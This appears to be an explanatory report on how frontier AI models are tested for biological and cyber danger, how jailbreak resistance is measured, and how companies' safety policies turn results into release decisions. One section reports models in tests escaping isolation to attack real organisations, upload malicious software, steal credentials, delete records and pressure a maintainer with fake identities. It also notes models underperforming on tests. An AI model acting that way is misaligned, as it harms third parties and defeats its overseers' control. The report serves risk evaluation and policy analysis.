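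The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence and used a type of virus not known to cause disease. Participants learned to measure small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced virus particles and measured RNA. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success in all three middle tasks.

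Four of the 77 people with access to models achieved this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The model group showed signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was just short of statistically significant (P = 0.059), but among people who attended nearly every session the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps across the last four tasks.

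Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under their model, is 0.74 to 2.62. AI help may therefore have no benefit, and a fivefold improvement is unlikely under the trial's conditions.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had little ability to spot these errors. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

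This null result is weak evidence about the models in the trial, and it can't rule out risk from later ones. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. GPT-6 Astra came out more than a year after the trial ended, and newer biology systems make fewer of the sequence errors that held participants back. People are also becoming more skilled at using models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

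The trial was easier than real weapons work in some respects because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so success would not show that a novice could make a weapon. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology, and says further laboratory trials could change that classification.

### Elicitation

Any capability score depends partly on how hard the testers tried, and letting a model work for longer can raise its score a lot. UK AISI limits each task in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges and expects that a larger budget would improve the results further.

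Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. A tester who stopped after one attempt would have underestimated what an attacker who kept trying could do.

Outside evaluators usually have less time and less access to the model than its developer, so they are more likely to miss an ability. Even the developer's own tests set only a lower limit on what the model can do. OpenAI says that more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out behaviour that neither it nor its partners saw in Astra.

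### Ruling out a danger

A model that finds and exploits a flaw in a real browser can do at least that much, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such results as a lower bound. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the prompt may have been poor, or the tester may have stopped too soon. Models may also recognise a test or underperform in it, which makes a low score weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

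Chance adds to the uncertainty. Suppose a model fails in all of 30 independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the probability equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

A true success rate of up to 9.5% is therefore still possible. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 attempts without a success, the smallest n for which 0.95^n is no more than 0.05. Ruling out 1% takes 299. With no successes, the upper limit on the true rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

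Someone with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Ruling out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence takes 59 attempts without a success, and testers rarely make that many at the longest exercises. UK AISI's published results for its cyber ranges come from ten attempts per model. At the same confidence level, ten failures would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

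The calculation also assumes that the test resembles what an attacker would do. Three hundred failures with a poor prompt are very little evidence that a good prompt would fail too. More attempts reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but only better elicitation reduces the risk that the tester used the wrong approach.

### Testing the safeguards

The simplest way to test how hard a model's protections are to get past is to count how many harmful requests it refuses. OpenAI tried a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on Astra without the classifiers that protect the public version. Astra refused 98.2% of the most serious biology prompts and 91.5% of the cyber prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and 59.0%, but the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, so the comparison overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker it had not used in training, to check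 that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attacks.

The refusal rate also depends on who chooses the requests. On SecureBio's own list, a protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, so the stronger protection also created more obstacles for legitimate researchers.

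A high refusal rate can be falsely reassuring because attackers can try again. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the public version has further protections. One of OpenAI's harder tests accounts for repeated attempts by counting the defence as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

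Testers worry especially about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind, and tries to make them hard to find. The effort spent searching for them is therefore part of the evidence. One measured portion of OpenAI's automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or almost 23 years on a single chip.

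The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms also tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Those criteria include how well the model performs the task after a jailbreak, since a jailbreak may get past the safeguards but leave the model less capable.

An unsuccessful search for a universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Safeguards that pass testing before release can fail when someone invents a new attack, so developers need to keep testing them after release. If the weights are public, testers must also check whether further training removes the protection. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data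 of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

### Real break-ins during tests

To elicit a model's full capabilities, evaluators need to run it without its usual safeguards and give it powerful tools and plenty of time. In 2026, several models attacked real organisations under these conditions. The attacks happened before or outside any public release, so restricting public access could not have prevented them.

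On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). According to Willison (2026), one of them had entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to its cybersecurity test.

Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents, which it analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared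 a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it recognised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the internet was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempts to conceal evidence or pursue other goals. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of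 the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

UK AISI had a similar incident, though it had opened the internet connection on purpose. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that sometimes only human vigilance had prevented it.

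UK AISI concludes from its own incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic that the risks are shifting. Harm can come from people who misuse public models, and also from capable models that exceed their authorised scope while developers or testers use them internally.

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But isolation can make a cyber test less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

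Simulations are safer, but testers who use different simulations can reach different conclusions. OpenAI's tests found that Astra respected security boundaries better than its predecessor. But in UK AISI's simulations, reported on September 28, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

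## How do companies turn test results into a release decision?

A test result leads to a decision only if someone with the authority to act compares it with a threshold. Developers set out who does this, and how, in their safety policies. As of December 2026, the versions in force are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026).

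A company may promise to respond to a model that crosses a threshold by withholding it until the risk is acceptable, by applying certain safeguards, or only by assessing the risk and publishing its reasoning. OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to withhold such models, although each decides for itself when the risk is acceptable. Anthropic made a similar promise until February 2026. It now promises to apply safeguards and publish risk assessments, and promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations.

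### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyberattacks. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

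The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. Without advanced AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for that specialist from design through deployment. The baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

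For models past CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, security controls against theft, and a continuing search for jailbreaks. For models past CB-2, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and share them with policymakers.

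Anthropic recommends stronger safeguards for the industry as a whole than it commits to itself. Once a model crosses the CB-2 threshold, it thinks the developer should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or steal its weights. That would probably require security around SL4, the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so crossing CB-2 would not by itself oblige the company to withhold a model.

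Internal experts draft a Risk Report covering the company's models, and other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The officer also approves individual deployment decisions, because Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each launch.

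The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board, normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the Trust need to give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report. The trust can demand an outside review. These arrangements make it harder to hide a bad decision, but the policy doesn't give any of these people a veto over an ordinary release.

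In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such protections. It removed that general commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI thinks an honest change is better than a promise the company would not keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

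Anthropic has also made its rules about evidence less specific. The 2023 policy named tests in advance and required them to detect danger early, while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the named tests with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that nobody could yet confidently say how large the safety margin should be. In 2026 it also stopped listing the controls future models would need and instead asked for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained.

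Each change has a sensible reason, since a list of tests written in 2023 would be of little use for a model built in 2026. But it is much harder for an outsider to check whether an argument was strong enough than whether a company ran a named test.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

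In cybersecurity, a model rated High removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. A model rated Critical can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development. After the Safety Advisory Group advises, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

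OpenAI acted on its assessment of GPT-6 Astra without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said that after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It later classified the model as Critical and released it in September with safeguards. Even the highest classification therefore does not prevent release if OpenAI's leadership accepts the safeguards.

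Under the 2023 framework, the company also promised to withhold models, but it tied release to a model's score after mitigation. Under the current version, it asks whether the safeguards around a High or Critical model are good enough. Assessing the model's ability separately from its safeguards makes the reasoning clearer but leaves more to judgment.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published after the 2025 revision, praises the clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Suppose one set of safeguards stops 90% of serious attempts at misuse and another stops 99.9%. The first lets through a hundred times as many, yet the framework has no figure that would rule it out. The objection seems right, although the board's power to reverse a decision provides some check.

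OpenAI has since added a separate document on how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind bases its policy on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. These levels cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR quotes the weapons threshold from version 3.0, the previous version of the framework. A model reaches this threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

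Google DeepMind's definition is closer to a risk threshold than Anthropic's and OpenAI's because it refers to expected harm. To apply it, the company's staff have to judge what attackers would do with the model as well as what the model can do.

When a model reaches a critical level, staff prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind has promised not to deploy a model broadly until a designated internal governance body has reviewed and approved the safety case.

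Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists the current version as the fourth in two years. Under the first, from May 2024, if a model set off the company's early warning tests before protections were ready, the company could put the model on hold or add other measures. Approval of a safety case is a more definite condition than this.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added more capability levels, a stricter security standard and a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the update an improvement overall. But it calls the governance section thin and says the framework still depends on internal judgment with little external accountability.

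### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The table compares four other policies as they stood in December 2025, when METR last compiled them. The thresholds are for biological weapons or weapons of mass destruction generally.

| Company | Threshold | What the company promises | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, such as small, low-skilled groups carrying out complex laboratory work | Withhold a high-risk model until mitigated; stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk | A leadership team, with no office named |
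| Microsoft | Four levels; "high" includes meaningful help for an expert with a novel weapon, or for a moderately skilled person with a known one | Reduce the risk to medium or low before release; halt development if it cannot manage the risk | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Amazon | The model can guide a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon | Apply safeguards before release; no condition for halting development | Senior leadership |
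| xAI | No described level of ability; the deployed model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Deploy only if the model meets that limit; no condition for halting development | No decision-maker named; "risk owners" for each area |

METR counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, but xAI's threshold is a limit on answered requests, which measures the model's safeguards rather than its capabilities. Unlike most of the other thresholds, this limit is a number that outsiders could check. However, xAI weakened it by describing its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize".

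Microsoft's definition has a different weakness, because both "high" and "critical" depend on whether the model provides "meaningful uplift", and two careful evaluators could interpret the same test results differently. Anthropic's biology decisions in the autumn of 2026 show how much depends on these interpretations.

### The biology decisions on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic had changed the threshold only a few months earlier, in May 2026. The equivalent of CB-2 in its 2025 policy was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and the examples included "substantially accelerating existing processes". The current definition is based on whether a model can replace a rare specialist. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the change. A model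 that makes experts much faster could have crossed the 2025 threshold without crossing the current one.

In September, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and treated the model as having reached CB-1. This was cautious, since the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models had not shown that novices clearly benefit in practice. The decision committed Anthropic to ASL-3 protections, and it released the model with them.

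For Anthropic's more capable Mythos models, the open question was whether they reached CB-2. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, though Anthropic held this judgment "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May.

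Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence from the model's system card. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders then scored their reports.

Some of the results suggest that Mythos 5.2 is powerful. The graders estimated that the work done with it would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. If 16 hours is two working days, people with Mythos 5.2 worked about seven and a half times as fast. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said that without the model they could not have finished in the time allowed.

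Other results suggest that the model could not replace a leading specialist. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging novelty and telling which technical details mattered.

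The feasibility scores are stronger evidence than the time savings, because CB-2 is about replacing expertise, not saving time, and because the savings depend on estimates of what people would have done without the model. A team of bacteriophage experts, like the one that wrote the highest-rated report, can also supply judgment that the model lacks. But low feasibility scores could understate the danger. Sixteen hours is a short time to plan a difficult project, and the teams had serious problems with the software and tools around the model, some unrelated to its ability.

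Anthropic therefore had to weigh conflicting results. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major system card, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but complains that the company collects a lot of data and then decides largely by feel. He asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

He also doubts that this method will predict a sudden increase in the models' usefulness. Scores rise a little with each model, and each rise seems too small to justify changing the classification. He expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' remaining failures, which would make them suddenly more useful.

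Suppose a model must succeed at all five steps of a project to complete it. It has a 90% chance of success at four of them and a 5% chance at the fifth, so its chance of completing the project is 0.9^4 × 0.05, or about 3%. If a new model or a better tool raises the fifth step to 90%, the chance of completing the project becomes 0.9^5, or about 59%. That is an 18-fold increase, but the average success rate per step rises only from 73% to 90%. An evaluator who tracked only the average would underestimate the increase in risk.

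Testing each step separately would help by showing the evaluator which weakness was limiting the model. Another remedy is to act on a forecast. Anthropic does this for its threshold on automated AI research, which it can treat as crossed when it expects the pace of progress to double. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met that threshold "based on what we expect from future models". According to the Mythos 5.2 system card from the day before, that model probably did not meet it. CB-2 has no provision for forecasts and covers only what a model can do now.

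A different decision on CB-2 would have had limited effects under Anthropic's policy. The company released the model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones. If Anthropic had judged that the model crossed CB-2, it could still have released both forms, but it would have had to extend its protections to more kinds of use and share its findings with policymakers.

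### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Several policies let a company relax its safety requirements if its competitors do less. OpenAI added the most explicit clause in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the risk has changed, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

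Anthropic promises to delay a model in only two situations, both concerning "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first applies when Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their protection or wait until it can.

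These promises do not cover the case in which a careless competitor is close behind, which may well be the most common one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it. The announcement to investors may mean that the company already has a highly capable model or will soon have one. The first promise would then depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

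A company can also build a comparison with other companies' models into the threshold itself. Meta's threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so another company's dangerous model could keep Meta's from crossing it, even without a separate clause about competitors. OpenAI's biology threshold instead compares the model with tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release can change how OpenAI handles a High model but not whether the model is rated High.

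The argument for such clauses is that a lone pause may not make anyone safer. In the earlier example, a model that raised each of 1,000 attackers' chances of success by 1 in 10,000 led to 0.1 extra expected successes. If a competitor has already released that model without safeguards, the number stays at about 0.1 when a second company releases an equally capable one. Strict safeguards on the second model would hinder legitimate users somewhat and protect almost nobody.

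Anthropic also argues that, in the longer term, if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The first argument holds only if the two models are equally capable. If the second company's model raises each attacker's chance of success by 3 in 10,000, releasing it unprotected triples the expected number of successful attacks to 0.3. Companies have an incentive to describe a competitor's model as comparable when their own is better. A company also seldom knows how well a competitor's safeguards work, so it would struggle to confirm rigorously that they are weaker.

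The main objection to letting a company relax its safeguards when a rival releases a high-risk model is that each company can cite another to justify lowering its own. OpenAI's conditions limit this, because if it must stay more protective than the competitor it cites, and the competitor follows the same rule, they can't both keep lowering their safeguards. But every other company may still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. The limit also fails if companies measure protection differently, because two of them could each sincerely believe that the other is less protective. According to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), OpenAI's change reflected growing commercial pressure to release models quickly, and a company under that pressure is poorly placed to judge whether its own exception applies.

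A company that relaxes its safeguards also gives up whatever influence it has over less careful competitors. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but if he is even partly right, a company that keeps its safeguards can lead competitors to improve theirs and so reduce the harm from their carelessness.

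The clauses are permissions, so a company can still choose to be stricter than its competitors. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Pausing general release costs Anthropic sales but does not require it to stop training models. It can therefore hold back products without giving up the research position that it wants to protect when it argues against pausing alone.

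## Should a risk score decide whether a model is released?

Mowshowitz asked what number would have made Anthropic classify Mythos 5.2 differently. A developer could answer that in advance by promising to withhold any model whose risk score exceeds a set limit. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had kept its promise. But a single number leaves out information needed for a good decision, and many of the figures used to calculate it are guesses.

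### Two releases with the same score

The simplest risk score multiplies likelihood by severity. Suppose release A has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and release B has a 20% chance of causing $50 million in damage.

Score of A = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

Score of B = 0.20 × 50 = 10

A limit on the score would treat the two releases alike, but there are good reasons to treat them differently. After harm of size 50, insurers could probably pay the victims and the developer could correct the model. Harm of size 1,000 might exceed what anyone could pay, and some catastrophes can't be undone. A regulator worried about catastrophes could therefore require the chance of any harm above 500 to be less than 0.5%. This rule would block A, which has a 1% chance of such harm, and allow B, whose harm is far below 500.

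Both calculations assume exact figures, which nobody has. Suppose A's true probability is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The middle estimate is still 1%, but the average is 3.7%, so A's expected harm rises from 10 to 37. If B's true probability is equally likely to be 5%, 20% or 50%, the average is 25% and the expected harm is 12.5. Uncertainty nearly quadruples A's score but raises B's by only a quarter. An estimate of 1% can be ten times too low, while an estimate of 20% can be at most five times too low because a probability can't exceed 100%.

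Uncertainty can also reverse the outcome of the regulator's rule. A developer that used only the lowest estimate for A, 0.1%, could release it. B would fail if one in 20 of its harmful cases caused harm of 600 instead of 50, because the chance of harm above 500 would then be 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, twice the limit. A numerical rule therefore has to specify who makes the estimate and which figure counts, such as the average or a cautious upper figure.

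### Why most developers use capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that risk thresholds should inform release decisions but not determine them alone. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds directly set the maximum acceptable risk. For example, a risk threshold might limit how much an AI system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. But risk is much harder to evaluate reliably than capabilities are.

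They therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct role.

A company could work backwards from a risk threshold to a capability threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 attackers, a company that accepts at most 0.1 extra successful attacks could let the model raise each attacker's chance of success by at most 1 in 10,000. It would then look for an ability that would raise the chance by about that much, and test the model for it. With 10,000 attackers, the limit would be 1 in 100,000.

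No practical trial could measure changes that small. The laboratory trial with 153 novices could not even distinguish a large drop in success from a doubling. Translating risk into capability therefore depends on expert judgment. Even so, critics can dispute specific assumptions if a company writes them down before testing.

Capability thresholds also go out of date. In cybersecurity, an ability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out. A company that never revisits its threshold could end up restricting a model for abilities that are already standard in security software.

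### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Some researchers are trying to make risk estimates good enough to use. Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do.

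Human experts and language models simulating experts estimated what an AI model's scores on two cyber benchmarks would mean for real attacks. Barrett and colleagues combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range of estimates and calculates the resulting harm. This produces a range of possible harms instead of a single figure.

An invented example shows why the separate factors matter. Suppose 50 groups each attack four times a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Now suppose that, with an AI model's help, 60 groups each attack five times a year, succeed 12% of the time and cause $1.1 million of damage per success. Each factor rises by at most 25%, but the expected damage almost doubles, to $39.6 million a year.

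Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by up to a factor of 16. Independent errors would partly cancel, but an error of a factor of four would still be quite possible. Releasing a model at $39 million and withholding it at $41 million would treat the estimate as more precise than it is.

The choice of benchmark is another source of error. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ExploitBench when the test used newer flaws, so a risk model based on the original score could greatly overestimate how much Astra helps attackers. Risk models are more useful for showing which assumption most affects the result, and therefore what to test next, than for producing a score to decide whether to release an AI system.

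### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic has proposed a score for the narrower decision of how urgently to respond when someone bypasses a model's cyber safeguards. It did so after a reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. It outlined four criteria that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

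In July, Anthropic turned the outline into a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An evaluator scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Common tools or weaker AI models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
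| Breadth | On how many targets or types of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

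Evaluators add the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Evaluators can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, if it gets worse when combined with another, or if it has already revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

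Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in common Java software, which became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, and the jailbreak receives a more severe rating. In the third case, someone gets a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three cases, but the tools available to attackers have changed.

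The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably get a low rating too. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This supports the company's view that the jailbreak was minor. But Anthropic helped design the scale, chose the comparison models and ran the tests, so an outside evaluator's rating would be more convincing.

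The most severe class includes jailbreaks that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. For this class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its June outline said it would use the scale to calibrate its responses, but gave no deadlines or specific actions for less severe classes. Without these, two companies that agree a jailbreak is CJS-3 could still respond at very different speeds, with one fixing it in a day and the other in a month.

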